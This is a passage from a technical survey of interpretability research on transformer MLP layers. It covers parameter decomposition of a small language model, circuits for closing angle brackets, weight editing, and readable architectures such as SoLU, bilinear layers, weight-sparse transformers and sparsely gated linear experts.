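The researchers trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the standard number of subcomponents to check whether their method splits features as larger transcoders do. Each decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents (counted by a different criterion from the one that gives 9,972), while transcoders used almost all their available features. This is good evidence that the method does not split features in the same way.

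A second test is less convincing. It counts two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions is above 0.5. Of the features in a small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in a larger one, while 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. But subcomponents from different runs often don't match at all, which makes multiple matches rare too. When only the random seed changed, a subcomponent's output direction and its closest counterpart had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders.

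The low similarity is itself a problem, because a second run of the method finds noticeably different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally good decompositions.

### Closing an angle bracket

After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. To see how, the researchers searched for the subcomponents that matter for this one prediction, again with an adversary, and 158 remained. They connected these in a graph. The strength of the edge from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

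(∂a_c/∂a_c′) · a_c′ · g_c′

where a is a subcomponent's activation, V·x, and the derivative includes only direct effects.

Attention layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, bring the information about the open bracket to the position of "v". A smaller graph, made without the adversary, shows the main path from there through the MLP layers:

1. In layer 2, subcomponent 2151 of W_in receives the information from the attention layer and activates subcomponent 1560 of W_out.
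2. Subcomponent 1560 raises the score of ">" directly. It also activates two subcomponents of W_in in layer 3, one of which responds to closing delimiters in general.
3. These two activate subcomponent 1414 of W_out in layer 3, which raises the score of ">" further.

Removing 1414 from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing 1560 lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other delimiters, such as ")", so it still predicted a closing delimiter but no longer the correct kind.

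The three ablations also suggest that the two pieces contribute separately to the prediction of ">" rather than acting as an AND, although one prompt can't settle this. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the separate removals lower the prediction by 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint removal lowers it by 3.22, almost exactly the sum. If 1560 worked only through 1414, removing both would have had no more effect than removing 1414 alone.

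The smaller graph has 14 subcomponents and predicts ">" correctly when everything else is removed, but it fails completely when an adversary chooses what to remove. The researchers saw most clearly in attention layer 1 that the easier test can mislead. Removing that layer's output subcomponents from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. But when the same subcomponents are removed from the 158-subcomponent graph, with everything outside the graph fully removed, the probability stays at almost 1, so the layer looks irrelevant.

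The researchers say in their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits. For example, the tests of the 200 agreement neurons in Llama 3.1 8B ablated whole groups of neurons at once, without choosing the most damaging subset.

### Changing every emoticon to a surprised face

Since the pieces add up to the model's real weights, researchers can edit one piece and put it back into the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". A rule that applied to every colon would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

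They found six subcomponents of W_out in layer 2 that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. In one of them, they kept the read direction V and replaced the write direction U with

−α · u_o / ‖u_o‖

where u_o is the direction that raises the score of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons.

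For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues used a standard method called LoRA to train a low-rank addition to the same matrix, with the aim of predicting "o" after the first character and leaving the other predictions unchanged. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the surrounding text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. They say they picked a favourable case, since the model has pieces devoted to emoticons.

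The edit shows that the label "start of an emoticon" was accurate enough to be useful. Making the edit didn't require understanding the nonlinearity, because W_out comes after GELU. The edited piece still responds to the same pattern of neuron activations, and only its output has changed.

### What happens at the neurons

Between W_in and W_out, the subcomponents have to pass through the neurons. Leaving out biases, the activation of a W_out subcomponent is

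a_out = Σ_i V_i · GELU(Σ_c U_ic · a_c)

where i runs over the 3,072 neurons and c over the subcomponents of W_in. The decomposition shortens the inner sum, because only a few subcomponents are important at a time. The outer sum still runs over every neuron.

The attributions in the bracket graph reduce this expression to one number per pair of subcomponents. That number measures how strongly one subcomponent influences the other on that text, but doesn't show which function computes the influence. Like the RelP scores for Llama's neurons, the attributions can't distinguish an AND from a plain sum.

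In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the interactions may be simpler than the number of neurons suggests. For example, one circuit might look up the city of the Eiffel Tower while another adds months modulo 12. If both changed the pre-activations of the same neurons at once, GELU would mix them and either result could be wrong. Training should therefore keep unrelated circuits from interacting. If so, researchers could study small groups of related subcomponents separately.

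This is a reason to expect separate groups, but it doesn't make any one group easier to understand. Within the Eiffel Tower circuit, the interaction at the neurons may be what retrieves the city.

To measure the interactions, the researchers calculated a matrix for the W_in subcomponents of each layer:

I(c, c′) = [Σ_i |U_ic|·|U_ic′| / Σ_i U_ic²] × [Σ_t |g_c·a_c|·|g_c′·a_c′| / Σ_t (g_c·a_c)²]

The first factor, the weight overlap, is large if both subcomponents write to the same neurons. The second, the activation overlap, is large if both are important and strongly active at the same token positions t. (The printed formula has g_c in both places, but the explanation below it uses g_c′ for the second subcomponent.) Each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

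Take a made-up layer with four neurons, three subcomponents and a text of four tokens:

| Subcomponent | Weights to the four neurons | g·a at the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

A and B share only the second neuron, so the weight overlap for A is 1/5 = 0.2. They are active together only at the second token, so the activation overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. The entry I(A, B) is the product, 0.05. The full matrix is

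| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.08 | 1 | 1.44 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1 |

A researcher could study A and B separately, but not without C, which is always active and strongly affects the neurons that both use. C affects A's neurons much more than A affects C's, so the matrix isn't symmetric.

The real matrices resemble this example. In layer 0, most entries are far below 1. Many of the large ones belong to pairs within the same component, a group of subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. Others come from a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the rest. Layer 1 has an especially large number of interactions, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition went partly wrong. It also uses the fewest subcomponents, 848 compared with 3,709 in layer 0.

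An important interaction can have a small entry. Suppose one subcomponent responds to "Michael" and another to "Jordan", each with activation 1 at 1,000 positions, and they are active together at 20. Even if they write to exactly the same neurons, their entry is only 0.02. But the model would need an AND of the two names at those 20 positions. Large entries can also mislead, because the matrix, like the interaction metric for crosscoders, includes contributions that simply add together.

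Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and point out that it ignores how much an interaction affects the model's output. They do not yet know whether researchers can interpret the nonlinear interactions well enough to reverse-engineer a model.

A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that a method built on sparsity would find the most important circuits, which may be active on a large share of tokens. The researchers replied that the method can find a piece that is always in use, and gave the example of two attention subcomponents that together make the model attend to recent tokens and are important almost everywhere. They said it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use at every position. Circuits that are active often but not always should be separable in theory, though the researchers don't know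 whether the current method could separate them in practice.

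## Models built so that their MLP layers can be read

Transcoders, neuron tracing and parameter decomposition all try to explain models that are already trained. Some researchers instead change the MLP layer before training to make it easier to read. The clearest success is the bilinear layer, because its output along any direction has an exact summary that doesn't get longer as the number of neurons grows. But building a more readable model doesn't explain the models we already have, and researchers have tested the readability of most of these designs only in small models.

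### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make features line up with single neurons. They replaced GELU with a function in which the neurons compete:

SoLU(z)_i = z_i · e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the pre-activation of neuron i, and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. In a layer with four neurons, the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature therefore keeps nearly all its strength if a single neuron represents it, but loses most of that strength if it is spread over several.

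Using SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. To fix this, the researchers added a normalization step after SoLU to rescale the layer's activations to a standard size. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size.

To measure readability, the researchers picked 60 random neurons from each model and spent a minute or two on each, looking at about 20 texts that strongly activated it, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in those built to be readable. Early layers, which the team had barely been able to understand before, now had interpretable neurons, including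 three that each respond to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch and Afrikaans). In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance.

The normalization step probably undoes part of what SoLU achieves. When SoLU shrinks a vector because it is spread over many neurons, the rescaling makes the vector large again before later layers receive it. The raters looked at the activations before this step, where such features are still small. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others. The performance results fit this suspicion, since the models got worse when SoLU shrank spread-out features and recovered when normalization made them large again. In a later note, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about their rating method, because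 a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is not.

### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, take the activation function out of a gated layer and keep only the product of its two projections, which is still nonlinear:

MLP(x) = W_out · ((W·x) ⊙ (V·x))

Let w_i and w′_i be the rows of W and V that belong to neuron i, and let c_i be the amount that its output weights write along a direction u. The layer's output along u is then

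u·MLP(x) = Σ_i c_i · (w_i·x) · (w′_i·x) = xᵀQx

with

Q = Σ_i c_i · w_i · w′_iᵀ

Each entry of Q determines how much the product of two input coordinates contributes to the output. All the neurons add to the same matrix, so with 768 input dimensions, Q is 768 × 768 whether the layer has 3,072 neurons or a million. The order of the coordinates in a product doesn't matter, so replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose doesn't change the output. This average is symmetric, so it has at most 295,296 different entries.

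An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q only stretches or flips, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors e_k with eigenvalues λ_k, which gives

xᵀQx = Σ_k λ_k · (e_k·x)²

Each term depends on only one input direction, so the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the input directions that matter most for u.

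The simplest interesting case is the product of two inputs, x₁x₂. Its matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

x₁x₂ = ¼·(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼·(x₁ − x₂)²

If the inputs are properties that are either absent (0) or present (1), this is an exact logical AND:

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Output |
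|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One property alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel.

Q also doesn't depend on which combination of neurons a layer uses to compute a given function. One bilinear neuron can compute x₁x₂ directly. Two can produce it by computing (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², with output weights ¼ and −¼. Three can produce it by computing (x₁ + x₂)², x₁² and x₂², with output weights ½, −½ and −½, the same method that three GELU neurons can use to multiply small numbers. Neuron-by-neuron descriptions of these three layers would differ, but all three have the same Q.

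### Why GELU has no such matrix

A sum of quadratic functions is still quadratic, so adding neurons never produces anything that Q can't hold. GELU neurons don't have this property. The expansion of GELU around zero continues after the squared term:

GELU(z) = z/2 + (z² − z⁴/6 + z⁶/40 − …)/√(2π)

Because z is a weighted sum of all the inputs, z⁴ contains products of up to four different inputs, z⁶ contains products of up to six, and so on without end. With 768 input dimensions, a table of the fourth-order terms alone would have about 14.6 billion entries, and it still wouldn't be exact.

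GELU neurons usually cannot be merged into fewer neurons. An exception is a pair whose input weights and biases are negatives of each other. Because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, one neuron plus a linear term can replace the pair. Otherwise, a neuron with different input weights or a different bias adds a function that no combination of the others can produce. The shortest exact description of a GELU layer is therefore, in general, the list of its neurons. A bilinear layer is exactly a quadratic function of its input, whereas a quadratic fitted to an ordinary layer is only an approximation.

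### Digits in the eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers with a single bilinear layer on handwritten digits. For each digit, they took u to be the direction that raises that digit's score and computed Q from the weights, without using any images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors match the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors match strokes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right.

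Few of each digit's 512 eigenvalues are large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, so the method finds similar patterns each time.

The eigenvectors also exposed a weakness in a model trained without noise added to the images. Some of its eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge, where digits rarely reach. The researchers used only these pixels to design a pattern that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. They derived the attack from the weights alone, so its success is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the model does.

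In another test, Pearce and colleagues knew the correct explanation in advance. A model had to recognize images that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target image. But this task suits the method unusually well, because (e·x)², where e is the eigenvector and x is the input, is large both for a pattern and for its opposite. The task came from a public interpretability challenge whose original model was not bilinear, so they had to train a bilinear one themselves.

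### "Not" and "good" in a small language model

In the middle of a language model, it is much less obvious which output directions to examine. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP layers' inputs and outputs.

Their main example comes from a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. One output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its Q has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, so it closely resembles the product of two inputs. One input represents the negation, and the other represents features that would normally raise the scores of negative words such as "bad". Either input alone activates both eigenvectors about equally and has little effect, while the two together mainly activate the one with the positive eigenvalue. The layer therefore computes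 an AND that reverses the sentiment of the next word.

The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, and even here, the activation calculated from the two eigenvectors has a correlation of only 0.66 with the real one. They also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variance, so much of it still depends on the smaller eigenvalues.

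The results also depend on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error hardly changed. Q is exact for any direction, but whether it looks simple depends on the direction, and the method doesn't include a way to find a good one.

There are two other limits. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but features in superposition overlap, so an eigenvector might not correspond to a single feature. Q also describes only one layer. If one bilinear layer feeds directly into another, the output contains products of four inputs, and the number of terms grows quickly again.

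### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared the average loss of small story-writing models that differed only in their MLP layers:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Bilinear layers needed about 6% more data to match SwiGLU, but each training step was faster. At this size, readability costs almost nothing.

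They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU layers. The gate in such a layer applies the function

Swish_β(z) = z / (1 + e^(−βz))

with β = 1. At β = 0 this becomes z/2, which is linear, and the layer is bilinear. The researchers lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens of further training and continued for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control model trained on the same text with β left at 1, and the gap was still shrinking.

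This is the closest anyone has come to explaining an ordinary model with bilinear layers. But the converted TinyLlama might compute its answers differently from the original. Pearce and colleagues compared only the two models' losses and did not examine the converted model's eigenvectors.

### Removing almost all the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept GELU but simplified its input. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the model. A neuron in such a model may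 have nine inputs, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small.

To compare these models with ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still solved it when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activation. When the sparse and dense models had comparable loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections.

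The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

These neurons are readable, but they make little use of the nonlinearity. They distinguish individual tokens, which a matrix could also do. The other two circuits that the researchers explained by hand rely mainly on attention. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, for example, the softmax in an attention head turns the depth of a list into a yes-or-no decision. The last MLP layer contributes too, but replacing its output with a linear function raised the loss only about a fifth as much as removing it. So the examples have clean connections, but they show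 little about what MLP neurons compute together.

### Can one read a single weight?

With so few weights left, it is practical to study what each one does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate rules describing these places. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

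To test a rule, the researchers removed a weight, then restored it only at the positions where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.0004. The rule passes if restoring the weight at those positions removes at least 0.0003 of the increase, restoring it only at the other positions removes at most 0.0001, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions.

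| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that holds reliably on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better, though most of their remaining weights still have no reliable rule. The gap may be partly because removing one weight from a dense model changes so little that the effect is hard to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that their rules predict when a weight matters, not what it computes. Still, the rules can make a neuron's label more precise. For example, one neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

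### From sparse models to ordinary ones

According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros do little to speed them up. The researchers also could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They don't expect such models ever to compete with the most capable ones. One of them also describes the need to train a new model as a downside in a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

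Researchers can still learn about ordinary models in two ways. The first is to look for mistakes that sparse and dense models share. The bracket circuit averages its signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long nested list should dilute the signal until the model treats the list as unnested. The sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models count brackets in a similar way, although a shared weakness can have different causes.

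The second is to train a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of a particular dense model and back. In the sparse model, the researchers changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar attempt to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer dense model, and the researchers call them preliminary.

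Even in a sparse model, the circuits may not reflect what the model computes. Drori (2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence of this problem in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of it. Their circuits work when all the other parts of the model are fixed at their average values, but early experiments suggested that a stricter test, which replaces those parts with values from random texts, is much harder to pass.

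### Neurons without an activation function

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes the idea of sparsity in a cheaper direction. His layer has a very large number of neurons, but a gating network selects only a few of them for each token. In the simplest version, the output is

MLP(x) = Σ_(i selected) g_i · v_i · (w_i·x)

where w_i and v_i are the neuron's input and output weights. The gating network calculates a score for every neuron, keeps the eight highest scores and uses them as the factors g_i. The full layer adds up several such sums. There is no GELU or any other activation function.

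When the factors g_i are fixed, the layer is a single low-rank matrix, so Schug describes each token as passing through a linear circuit that the gating network assembles. But the factors depend on the input. Even while the same eight neurons stay selected, each one multiplies two numbers computed from x, much as a bilinear neuron does. The nonlinearity therefore comes partly from the choice of neurons and partly from this product, and calling the circuit linear leaves out both.

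Unlike weight sparsity, this design seems to save compute. Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and gave each type of layer the same number of arithmetic operations. His layer's perplexity was lower than or similar to that of ordinary GELU layers, SwiGLU layers, a design that chooses among large groups of neurons, and an earlier one that, like his, chooses single neurons. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an activation function to his layer raised perplexity from 18.2 to 20.8 with GELU and to 20.6 with Swish. However, equal operations don't mean equal training time, because current hardware favours dense layers. Even the largest training run was small by commercial standards.

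Schug tested readability only on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. He compared tokens by their gating factors, assuming that similar factors mean similar circuits. The closest matches for "dog" included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and names matched other names. For "wore", the closest matches had no apparent connection.

He also tested whether these circuits carry facts, such as that the model should favour "slow" after "The turtle was". He replaced the gating factors with those from a sentence about a different noun and measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and larger when he replaced the factors at the noun than at the last word. The gating factors therefore influence which fact the model recalls. But Schug did not work out what the selected neurons compute from their input, even though each circuit is a small matrix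 that one could analyse directly.
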